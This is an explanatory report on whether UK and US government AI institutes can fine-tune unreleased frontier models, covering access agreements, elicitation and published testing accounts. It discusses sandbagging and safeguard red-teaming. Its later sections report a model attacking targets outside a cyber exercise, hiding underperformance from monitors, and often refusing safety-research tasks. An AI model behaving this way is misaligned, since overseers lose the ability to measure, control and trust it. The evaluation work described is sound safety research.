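# Fine-tuning access for government AI institutes testing unreleased frontier models

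## Who tests unreleased models, and what fine-tuning would let them do

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test the most capable AI models, some of them before release. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep their models on their own servers and decide, by voluntary agreement, what an outside tester may do with them. At a minimum, the tester can send a model questions and read the answers. With fine-tuning access, the tester can also have the model trained on data it chooses, and then test the changed model. People disagree about whether the institutes should have this access to unreleased models.

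### The two institutes

The British government set up UK AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks: the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber-attacks, and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, noted that the institute had dropped work on bias and misinformation, and thought it seemed to have dropped work on AI escaping human control too. But the institute, which has over 100 technical staff, now lists control among its research areas, along with alignment. Alignment research tries to give models the aims their developers intend, and control research tries to contain models that turn out to have other aims.

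The American body has changed its name twice. The Biden administration created it as the US AI Safety Institute after an executive order of October 2023 and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the institute's first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become CAISI, which Carvao (2025) read as a shift in emphasis from safety to secure innovation. By late October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes as "recently renamed". The new name probably follows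 from an executive order that, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026), replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch. CAISI is still the more familiar abbreviation.

In *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, NIST tells CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and to examine foreign models for backdoors and other hidden behaviour. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) put CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's, and reported in November 2026 that CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

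Neither institute can compel a developer to hand over a model. UK AISI has no legal power to do so and relies on the companies' goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026), and CAISI works through voluntary agreements. Both governments have begun to press developers a little harder for access. A US executive order of June 2026 asks them for up to 30 days' early access to certain models, but the scheme is voluntary (Federation of American Scientists, *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). In Britain, ministers tabled a clause in October 2026 that would let the government inspect AI companies and test their systems (Smith, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, 2026). A month later, *Guardrails for growth* (House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) still listed the lack of statutory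 powers for model access among ten gaps in Britain's arrangements.

Much of the testing consists of fixed, scored tasks. FedScoop describes one such test, DualChem, which Scale AI built in partnership with CAISI. It has 600 "dual-use" chemistry questions, about procedures that might serve either a legitimate chemist or someone making a weapon. Scale ran about 30 leading models on it. They were right about half the time, and the best model was right about 67% of the time. A low score on a test like this is hard to interpret, because the model may not know the chemistry or may have declined to answer.

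### What the developer holds and what the tester sees

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to predict what text comes next. The weights hold everything the model learned in training, so anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run or alter the model. Some developers publish their weights, while developers of closed models keep them private. Outsiders use a closed model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send text to the developer's servers and receive text back.

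A model trained only on ordinary text has no particular tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Developers add that tendency through refusal training, which is further training on examples where the correct response to a harmful request is to decline. They also filter the finished product's questions and answers, monitor for misuse, and ban accounts. Together, these measures are usually called safeguards.

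Refusals make it harder to measure how dangerous a model is. If a tester asks how to culture a pathogen and the model declines, the tester learns that refusal training worked on that wording, but not whether the model could describe the method if it didn't refuse. This gap matters because users regularly find phrasings, known as jailbreaks, that get past refusals. Developers can close much of it by lending the tester a helpful-only model, a version trained to answer any request, including harmful ones. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that querying such a version with the filters off gives a better idea of how far the dangerous capabilities might extend. However, training a model not to refuse does not make it any better at an unfamiliar kind of task, and the tester has to trust that the helpful-only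 version is otherwise as capable as the one the public will get.

### How fine-tuning works

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, on a much smaller scale than its original training. A tester might, for example, want to know how well a model can find security flaws in software.

The tester begins by choosing examples: say, 200 programs, each with an expert's description of the flaw in it. The training software gives the model one of the programs and goes through the expert's description word by word (strictly, token by token, a token being a word or a piece of one). At each word it looks up the probability that the model gave to the word the expert actually wrote. The error, or loss, is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. A probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3, a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.7, and complete certainty gives zero. For a description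 of T words the average loss is

L = −(1/T) × Σ log p(word t | the program and the words before t)

Next the software calculates the gradient, which is how much a slight increase in each weight would raise or lower this loss. It then moves each weight a tiny distance in the direction that lowers the loss and goes on to the next examples, usually making several passes through the whole set. Afterwards the tester tests the model again on programs that were not among the 200, because a model can memorise 200 descriptions without getting any better at finding flaws.

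This procedure is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate correct answers that someone supplies. In reinforcement learning, the tester supplies tasks and a way to score attempts instead of answers. The model tries each task many times, a grader scores each attempt (a program might check whether an attack got into the target machine), and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This suits tasks where success is easy to check but correct solutions are hard to write. It takes much more computing, because the model has to generate all those attempts. It also needs some successes to build on, because if every attempt fails, they all get the same score and there is nothing to reinforce. A tester can get around this by first training the model on a few worked solutions and then switching to reinforcement learning.

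Testers could do all of this without holding the weights. Companies already sell fine-tuning of some closed models as a service; Charnock and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure platform. The customer uploads a file of examples, the provider trains the model on its own machines, and the customer queries the new version through the API. The provider can also reject examples that it considers harmful. That is sensible for a commercial service, but an institute testing knowledge of weapons would need such examples, so Charnock and colleagues list "unfiltered" fine-tuning as the option for evaluators. A tester with its own copy of the weights could train by any method, on any data, without showing the developer anything, but it would also have to protect the weights from theft by criminals and foreign intelligence services.

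### Elicitation and sandbagging

Testers use the term "elicitation" for getting a model to perform as well as it can on a task. They can write better prompts, give the model tools such as a code interpreter, allow it more attempts, or train it.

A hypothetical example shows why the testing method matters. A tester has 100 hacking tasks, and with careful prompting the model solves 20 of them. The tester then fine-tunes the model on a dozen other tasks with their solutions, and it solves 45 of the original 100. The tester has to decide whether 20% or 45% describes the risk.

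Which figure is more relevant depends partly on who might misuse the model. If the public will have access only through an API without fine-tuning, users on release day will be in roughly the same position as the tester who used prompts, so 20% is the better estimate. That figure may soon be too low, because people get better at prompting a model the longer they have it. If the developer plans to sell fine-tuning, or if someone might steal the weights, 45% is closer. Charnock and colleagues similarly call fine-tuning access especially valuable for models that users will be able to modify.

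The other part depends on what the training did. A dozen examples are very unlikely to have taught the model to hack. More likely, it already had most of the skill and learned something simpler, such as the format of the answer or to keep trying after a failed attempt. If the tester had used 50,000 examples, the model might have learned something new, and the score would reflect the tester's data as much as the model the developer built. There is no agreed number of examples at which training goes from bringing out a skill to teaching it.

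The model can score at least 45%, and another team with better examples might have reached 60%. Charnock and colleagues write that fine-tuning gives a more reliable upper bound on capability, but this is true only in a loose sense.

The original 20% could also be the result of sandbagging, in which a model conceals its true capabilities during a test. The model might give wrong answers because something in the set-up suggests that a high score would lead to restrictions or retraining. These deliberate mistakes can look just like honest ones. The model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, sometimes reveals them, and Charnock and colleagues list access to it as a help in telling apparent underperformance from a real limit. Training pushes the weights towards right answers whatever the cause of the wrong ones. A jump from 20% to 45% after a dozen examples is therefore some evidence of sandbagging,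 but weak evidence, because a model that had only misunderstood the answer format could improve just as much.

### Three depths of access

Charnock and colleagues sort what a tester might do into three depths, which also help define the access levels they propose. In the table, checkpoints are copies of the model saved at earlier points in its training, and activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes as it processes a text.

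| Depth | What the tester can do | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send queries and read outputs. The developer may add raw reasoning, a helpful-only model, checkpoints, or the option to switch filters off | None |
| Grey-box | See some of the internals, such as activations and the probability the model gives to each possible next word | Fine-tuning on the tester's own data |
| White-box | See and change all activations and gradients, and inspect the filters directly | Fine-tuning with a custom loss function |

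The two kinds of training in the table differ in who writes the formula for the error. With grey-box access, the tester picks the examples and the developer's training software calculates the error in its usual way. With a custom loss function, the tester rewrites the formula, for instance to penalise refusals directly while keeping the model's answers to ordinary questions steady. Reinforcement learning with the tester's own grader is not in the table and seems to fall somewhere between the two.

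Evaluators can have deep access to a model without holding its weights. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators can do even white-box work through an API that leaves the weights on the developer's servers, or on the developer's premises.

The labels are also less precise in use than they look in a table. When Charnock and colleagues introduce the three depths, following earlier work by Stephen Casper and others, they put fine-tuning under white-box access, but their detailed descriptions divide it between grey and white. A developer may also offer one item in a row and withhold the rest, so a tester who has seen only word probabilities has had grey-box access without training anything.

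## What the agreements say about access

The public text of the institutes' agreements with developers does not mention fine-tuning. This omission means more for the British agreements, because the government has published its memoranda with three developers in full. For the American agreements, the public has little more than press releases.

| Date | Parties | Legal force | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
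| November 2023 | Ten companies, ten countries (the UK and US among them) and the EU | Chair's statement, not a contract | Full text |
| August 2024 | US institute with OpenAI and with Anthropic | Not binding | Press release |
| February 2025 | UK with Anthropic | Not binding | Full text |
| July 2025 | UK with OpenAI | Not binding | Full text |
| December 2025 | UK with Google DeepMind | Not binding; lasts 36 months | Full text |
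| By May 2026 | CAISI with OpenAI and with Anthropic, renegotiated | Voluntary | A sentence or two |
| May 2026 | CAISI with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Voluntary | Press release |
| May 2026 | UK AISI with Microsoft | Not stated | Announcements by both sides |

### Bletchley and the UK-US partnership

The first offer of early access came in June 2023, before either institute existed. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would give UK researchers early access to new models for safety research, as Morrison reported in *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week*.

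That November Sunak hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where governments and companies met on the second day to discuss testing. The outcome was a softly worded chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). The participants "recognised the importance of" working together to test the next generation of models. They agreed that models should be tested for dangerous capabilities before and after deployment, and that governments had an "increasing role" in seeing that outsiders carried out evaluations. But developers remained responsible for devising and conducting safety tests, and no company promised to give a government a model. The governments' role also mainly covered models "developed within their countries", which gave Britain a better claim to test the models of London-based Google DeepMind than those of OpenAI or Anthropic. The participants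 added, however, that countries where a model was only in use still had their own duty to protect their citizens.

British officials presented the outcome as something firmer. In a press release, the UK government called it a move away from leaving the safety of frontier models solely to the companies. In UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* (May 2024), the institute's chair referred to "the testing agreement at Bletchley". Someone who saw only that phrase would think the companies had promised access to their models.

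Early in 2024, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta also pressed the institute for more detail on how long its tests would take and what would happen if it found a risk. The Financial Times reported this, and The Verge summarised the story in *AI developers want the UK to move faster in testing AI models*. The institute already had access to some unreleased models, including Google's Gemini Ultra, but no policy stopped a company from releasing a model that testers had found risky. A written access agreement would normally settle such questions, so the companies probably had none, or had one with very little in it.

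By May, UK AISI had tested one frontier model before its release and reported "real engagement" from the leading companies on further tests. A developer that withheld its models during these months would have disappointed the British government but would not have broken any term of the Bletchley statement, which contains nothing about training.

In April 2024 Michelle Donelan and Gina Raimondo, then the UK technology secretary and US commerce secretary, signed a memorandum on cooperation between the two countries' institutes. According to UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*, the institutes would test models jointly, exchange staff and research, and "share model access". Neither institute owned the models, so a developer could presumably object if one institute passed its access to the other. The institutes could share test results more easily. UK AISI tested Anthropic's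 Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024 and sent the results to its American counterpart, as FedScoop noted in *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*.

The US and UK governments restated the partnership in a wider technology deal in 2025. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America* includes a few lines on the institutes. These cover measurement standards, a better understanding of the most advanced models, and staff exchanges, but not sharing access to models. The omission may mean nothing, since the passage is so short.

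### The August 2024 memoranda

The US institute's first agreements with developers were two memoranda of understanding, one with OpenAI and one with Anthropic, announced on 29 August 2024. NIST wrote in the press release that each memorandum "establishes the framework for" the institute to receive access to "major new models" from the company "prior to and following their public release".

The sentence gives no test for what makes a new model "major", so a company could perhaps treat a modest update as outside the agreement. "Prior to" might mean two months or two days. NIST did not define "access" either, which could mean anything from a login for the finished product to a copy of the weights. "Establishes the framework for" is weaker than "provides", because it suggests that the parties would agree on the details later, perhaps model by model.

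The memoranda also provided for joint research on evaluating capabilities and safety risks and on reducing those risks. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies. Fine-tuning could fall under joint research as easily as under access. For example, a study of how far prompting falls short of fine-tuning in revealing capabilities would count as evaluation research, and a company might allow it on an old model but not on an unreleased one. The press release does not show whether anyone had such a study in mind.

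The company executives who welcomed the deals described their purpose but not their terms. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, quoted Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, who expected the institute to "rigorously test our models before widespread deployment". Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, hoped the work would inform best practice. Jackson described the memoranda as not legally binding and contrasted them with SB-1047, a California bill that carried penalties and that the state's legislature was passing that week. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that it was important for this to happen "at the national level", which Jackson took as a dig at the bill.

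FedScoop judged that the memoranda went deeper than the voluntary commitments 16 companies had already made to the Biden administration, because they let the government review the models themselves. This is fair, but the earlier commitments were not agreements to give models to a government tester.

The full texts of the memoranda do not seem to be public. No copy is known to have been published by NIST or the companies, or released under the Freedom of Information Act, the US law that lets anyone request federal records. Someone may have obtained the memoranda without publicising them. The Act lets agencies withhold confidential commercial information, and a company could argue that this covers its terms for giving access to an unreleased model.

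A dispute over another document suggests that a request would meet resistance. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that Protect Democracy, a non-profit, asked for information about the framework, its legal basis and the companies taking part, and sued four government bodies on 1 September. The two sides reached an agreement that month. The government then declined to produce key documents anyway, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

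The parties have replaced or amended the 2024 memoranda, so publishing the originals would not settle what CAISI may do now.

### Britain's memoranda with three developers

The British memoranda are easier to assess because they are public. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, UK AISI's parent department, signed them as part of an effort to attract investment and bring AI into public services. A small part of each memorandum concerns the institute.

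Peter Kyle and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the first agreement, the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), on 13 February 2025. Most of it concerns AI tools for government services, scientific research, supply chains and start-ups. In the one sentence about the institute, the parties agree to "continue their research collaboration" on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems. The memorandum does not mention access to models. UK AISI had already tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release eight months earlier, so access to an Anthropic model did not depend on a provision in this memorandum.

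The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (July 2025) is vaguer. The two sides "will collaborate" to understand and reduce security risks, but the memorandum lists only what this "may include", namely joint safety research, work on safeguards, and an expansion of OpenAI's existing partnership with UK AISI through a new programme for sharing technical information. That programme could consist only of briefings by OpenAI's engineers, and the parties again wrote nothing about access to models.

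The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (December 2025) commits Google DeepMind to "providing AISI with priority technical access to its frontier models" as part of joint research on safety, security and the resilience of society. Of the three British memoranda, only this one includes a commitment on access to frontier models for testing or safety research.

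"Priority" most likely means ahead of other users. Another section of the same document gives British scientists "priority access" to the company's scientific tools, such as AlphaGenome, and the word seems to have that meaning there. "Technical" is less clear. It might distinguish the institute's access from that of ordinary customers, in which case it could include looking at the model's internals or training it. It might equally mean that technical staff will use the model. The commitment also does not specify unreleased models, though priority would mean little for a model that everyone can already use.

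On the same day, UK AISI and Google DeepMind agreed a separate research memorandum. UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes shared access to data and ideas, joint publications, and first projects on monitoring models' chains of thought and AI's economic effects. The institute said the partnership would build on their existing work testing frontier models, but it did not describe the terms of that testing.

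All three government memoranda are voluntary and not legally binding. Each is also "without prejudice" to any binding agreements, meaning it does not affect them, and the Google DeepMind version specifies "existing or future" agreements. A confidential contract between a developer and the institute could therefore set out how testers must protect a model, which versions they get and whether they may train it. However, "without prejudice" is a standard legal phrase and is not evidence that such contracts exist.

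### The American agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They cover evaluations before release, assessment afterwards and "targeted research". By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives more detail about access than the 2024 press release did. It states that developers "frequently provide CAISI with models that have reduced or removed safeguards" so that evaluators can examine national security risks thoroughly.

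NIST is describing what developers usually do, and it does not say that the agreements require it. The word "frequently" also means that CAISI may have had to run some tests with the safeguards on. "Reduced or removed safeguards" could mean, for example, that a developer switches off the filters around a model that still refuses dangerous requests, or that it supplies a helpful-only version. In either case the developer decides what to change, and CAISI may have no way to ask for further training. Testers with this kind of access would meet fewer refusals, but they would miss skills that only further training would bring out.

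The agreements also support testing in classified environments, which are secure systems where cleared staff can handle secret material. Tests on nuclear or biological weapons may need this because the questions and correct answers can be secret. Evaluators from across government can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts that CAISI convenes from several agencies.

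Classified testing does not necessarily include fine-tuning access. If a developer installed a copy of the model on government machines, testers there would have access to the weights and could technically train it. But the developer might instead run the model in a secure part of a commercial cloud and let the testers only send it questions. NIST did not specify either arrangement. It did say that the parties had drafted the agreements flexibly to keep up with advances in AI, which may well leave them to agree on the depth of access for each test.

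OpenAI and Anthropic also had new terms by this point. A spokesperson told Axios, for *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, that the companies' partnerships with CAISI were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs". The work had continued under the Trump administration, and in September 2025 NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) credited CAISI and UK AISI with helping both companies find and fix security problems in their systems. The public explanation of the changes is one clause in the May 2026 press release, where NIST said they were meant to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. The new terms might give CAISI deeper or shallower access than before, or might only change what the tests cover.

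Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes the agreements it signed at the same time with CAISI and UK AISI. Microsoft and CAISI will develop shared datasets and procedures for adversarial assessments, which probe a model for unexpected behaviour and ways to misuse it. Microsoft will also work with UK AISI to study methods for evaluating high-risk capabilities, the strength of safeguards, and how chatbots behave with users in sensitive situations. Any of this work could involve fine-tuning. For example, a shared dataset of hacking problems could be used to train a model or to test it. Microsoft did not mention training its models for the institutes, and neither did UK AISI in its one-line summary of the partnership.

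The companies made another set of promises in September 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord is voluntary and concerns internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

### Why access to a model does not settle whether testers may train it

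A memorandum can promise an institute access to major new models before release without specifying what that access includes. Under the same wording, one developer could give the institute's staff an API account two weeks before launch, with the filters on. Another could supply a helpful-only version two months before launch, let the institute upload 5,000 examples of its own, train the model on them and give the institute the result.

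The promise is too vague because a developer must do more to let a tester fine-tune a model than to let them query it. A developer preparing to launch a model already has it running on its servers and can easily give a tester an account. To let the tester fine-tune it, the developer needs training software that works on the new model and the computing power to run it. It also has to store a separate changed version and decide whether to accept training data about weapons or hacking. The alternative is to hand over the weights, which most developers of closed models guard closely. A company could sincerely promise access without having considered these requirements.

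No public wording, whether a clause or an official description of one, gives an institute the right to fine-tune an unreleased model on data it chooses. The public wording also contains no clause limiting testers to queries, and no statement by either side that an institute asked to train a model and the developer declined. This silence is compatible with a confidential right to fine-tune, permission for particular tests, a private refusal, or nobody ever having raised the subject.

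How likely each possibility is depends on the agreement. The British memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI are poor evidence either way, because they do not mention access to models, even though at least Anthropic had already given UK AISI such access. The 2024 American press release is nearly as uninformative. It did not mention models with weakened safeguards, but less than two years later NIST described them as a frequent part of CAISI's testing.

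The May 2026 press release is better evidence. In it, NIST explained how CAISI tests models thoroughly, mentioning weakened safeguards and classified environments but not fine-tuning. If CAISI had regularly fine-tuned unreleased models, this would have been a natural place to say so. The omission makes a general right to fine-tune somewhat less likely, though press releases are short and an agency could have good reasons not to disclose its methods. CAISI's own reports might have clarified this, but it has stopped publishing them. Congress began asking why in August 2026, according to ABC News.

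A clause that settled the question of fine-tuning access would need to be much more specific than anything the parties have published. It would have to name the version of the model, because permission to train an older model is of limited use in judging an unreleased one. It would have to state whether the institute could use reinforcement learning or only supply worked examples, whether the developer could inspect or reject the data, and how much computing power the institute could use. It would also need to set a date by which the trained model would be ready, because an institute that received it just before launch would have no time to test it.

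## What access testers report receiving

The agreements do not specify how deep the access goes, so the accounts developers and testers have published about particular models are better evidence. Several are detailed, especially on safeguards, but none describes an institute fine-tuning a model before its release. OpenAI's survey answers nearly rule this out for three of its models.

### GPT-4 in 2023

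The question of fine-tuning access came up before either institute existed. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI gave early access to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose testing team later became METR. ARC wanted to find out whether the model could copy itself onto new machines and acquire money and computing power without human help.

OpenAI published its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) with a system card, a document describing the model's risks and how OpenAI tested for them. According to the card, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had several early versions of the model but "did not have the ability to fine-tune it". ARC did not have the final version either. Instead of fine-tuning the model, ARC connected it to a simple program that let it run code, reason in steps and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC then set it tasks such as installing an open-source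 language model on a new server, and concluded that the versions it had tested were ineffective at replicating on their own.

The released version of GPT-4 could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems than the earlier versions, which was relevant to some of the weaknesses that had limited them. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge these capabilities, and it released GPT-4 before that work was done.

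In 2023 a leading developer accepted in print that an outside tester had to train the model to get a reliable answer. This may not fully apply to current models. GPT-4 had little training as an agent, but developers now train their models heavily for it, so a tester's fine-tuning may add less than it would have then.

### The September 2025 accounts

On 12 September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with the two institutes. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) has the most detail on UK AISI, which in May 2025 began red-teaming OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, attacking them to find weaknesses. The work covered GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for the user.

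OpenAI gave UK AISI non-public prototypes of its safeguards, helpful-only versions of its models, and its internal guidance on what counts as biological misuse. UK AISI could also read the chain of thought of OpenAI's safety monitors, separate models that check conversations for signs of misuse. This made it easier to see where a monitor was going wrong. OpenAI switched off some safeguards during the tests so that UK AISI could examine the others separately. It also suspended the system that bans suspicious accounts, which would otherwise have kept locking the testers out.

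The two teams met roughly once a week from May until OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, a month after it released ChatGPT Agent. UK AISI would probe a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and UK AISI would try again, sometimes on a configuration OpenAI had built for the purpose. UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, to others by correcting how it enforced its policies, and to others by training its classifiers, the filters that sort harmful text from harmless. The only training in the account is OpenAI's training of these classifiers, which did not change the underlying model.

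OpenAI gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, which helped the team learn how the system was built, but CAISI did its red-teaming later, on the released product. It found two new security vulnerabilities, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar access for both institutes. The institutes tested several versions of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which are filters meant to detect jailbreaks, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. Anthropic supplied models with protection ranging from none to full, so that testers could develop an attack on an undefended model and then refine it against progressively stronger defences. It also shared design documents, known vulnerabilities and detailed content rules. The testers could see the score that a classifier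 gave to each piece of text, so they knew how close an attempt had come to getting through. Anthropic responded to one flaw they found by restructuring its safeguards instead of patching that flaw alone.

Neither company lists fine-tuning among the things it provided. UK AISI did not complain of any shortage of access, and in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, a statement published the same day, it credited both companies with "the in-depth model access necessary to carry out this work".

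Most of this work was about safeguards, which weakens the omission as evidence. A team trying to get past a filter doesn't need to change the model behind it, and most of the people the filter is meant to stop couldn't change it either. Both companies also presented their lists as examples of what they had shared, not as complete lists. Anthropic's remark about helpful-only models is more relevant. It wrote that these versions let testers benchmark capabilities and score harmful outputs precisely. Fine-tuning might raise scores on capability benchmarks, but Anthropic mentioned only the helpful-only versions as a way to do this benchmarking.

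The "in-depth" access gave the institutes a detailed view of the safeguards, including the monitors' reasoning and the classifiers' scores. Their reported access to the models was black-box. They could query several versions, with and without protections, but neither company mentions access to activations, gradients or weights.

### What developers told the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI developers in a regular index and sends them a survey. One of its questions is about the developer's latest model. It asks for the highest level of technical access that any outside evaluator had before release, and offers five answers:

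1. the standard API with the usual filters
2. the API with safety filters switched off
3. a helpful-only model, or a base model that has had no refusal training, without filters
4. a "Fine-tuning interface without safety gatekeeping"
5. direct access to read and change activations or weights.

The Future of Life Institute first published answers to this question in July 2025, when three developers completed that part of the survey. It repeated the question in its *AI Safety Index Report* (December 2025) and *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). The table shows the highest level each developer reported. A dash means no answer.

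| Developer | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Helpful-only (o3) | Helpful-only (GPT-5) | Helpful-only (GPT-5.5) |
| Google DeepMind | – | Filters off (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Filters off (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Anthropic | – | – | – |
| Meta | – | – | Helpful-only (Muse Spark) |
| xAI | No outside testing | Helpful-only (Grok-4) | – |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | Filters off | Helpful-only (GLM-4.6) | No outside testing |

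That makes nine answers from five developers, and nobody chose fine-tuning or direct access to the model's internals.

OpenAI's answers are the most useful because it named both UK AISI and CAISI among the testers of o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and the question covers any of the testers named. If OpenAI answered correctly, neither institute had unfiltered fine-tuning access to any of the three models before release. OpenAI also told the Future of Life Institute that it had not itself fine-tuned GPT-5 or GPT-5.5 to excel at dangerous tasks. So it was not denying the institutes a test that it ran itself on those two models.

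None of the five answers fits a developer that lets a tester fine-tune a model but screens the training data first, as commercial services do. Such a developer would probably have chosen one of the lower levels. Screened fine-tuning would be of little use for studying weapons, but it might work for some other tests, such as checking whether a model is hiding an ability in mathematics.

The other developers' answers contain less information about the institutes. Google DeepMind named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as testers of Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Meta also listed only private organisations for Muse Spark. If UK AISI or CAISI tested those models under separate arrangements, the answers may not cover that testing. Some answers are also doubtful. In July 2025 Zhipu AI reported a level of access and a period of more than three weeks, but wrote in the same survey that it "intend[ed] to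 share" its model with evaluators, whom it would not name.

Anthropic's is the most important missing answer, since the company has worked closely with both institutes. It returned the survey in both later editions but left this question blank each time. There is one clue in the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a company-by-company evidence sheet. It quotes a statement on Anthropic's transparency pages that external evaluations "use API access with zero-data-retention settings". This seems to describe querying, although a company can also offer fine-tuning through an API.

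### Models tested since late 2025

According to more recent accounts, the institutes have tested early versions of models and read their chains of thought. UK AISI used an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to look for signs of misalignment, such as attempts at self-preservation. For Claude Opus 4.7, the Future of Life Institute reports that UK AISI had one pre-release checkpoint for cyber tests and an unreleased checkpoint for studying misalignment. UK AISI could run the second checkpoint with reasoning on or off and read its full chain of thought.

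*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly et al., 2026) gives the clearest account of how UK AISI tests a pre-release snapshot. The researchers had four models, including a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, work as coding assistants inside a simulated AI company and watched for sabotage of safety research. They varied the purpose of the research, the kind of task, how much freedom the model had, and whether it faced replacement. They found no confirmed sabotage, though the Opus 4.5 snapshot often refused to help with safety research. None of these tests required changing the model's weights.

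UK AISI used a similar approach on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) summarises how UK AISI gave the model difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulated environment. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. UK AISI could read the raw chain of thought, and found that Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated. If Astra attacked only targets it correctly believed were fake, the result would be much weaker evidence about its behaviour in the real world. UK AISI was running further experiments on this when OpenAI published the card.

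Access to the chain of thought therefore helped UK AISI interpret a result that was ambiguous from the model's actions alone, but the chain of thought may not always be so informative. OpenAI reported in the same card that Astra's reasoning revealed less about misbehaviour than its predecessor's did. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on tests, Astra could do so without the company's monitors noticing. A tester who relies on the chain of thought to detect sandbagging has less evidence to work with for Astra than for earlier models.

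The depth of access also varies between testers and releases. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, had helpful-only checkpoints of Astra with the production filters off. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models, could read Astra's chain of thought but not that of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5.

The institutes sometimes lack much more basic access than permission to train models. OpenAI gave UK AISI early checkpoints of GPT-5.5, the final launch candidates, and, again, the reasoning of its safety monitors. But according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, OpenAI later updated the safeguards, and a configuration problem stopped UK AISI from checking that the final version worked.

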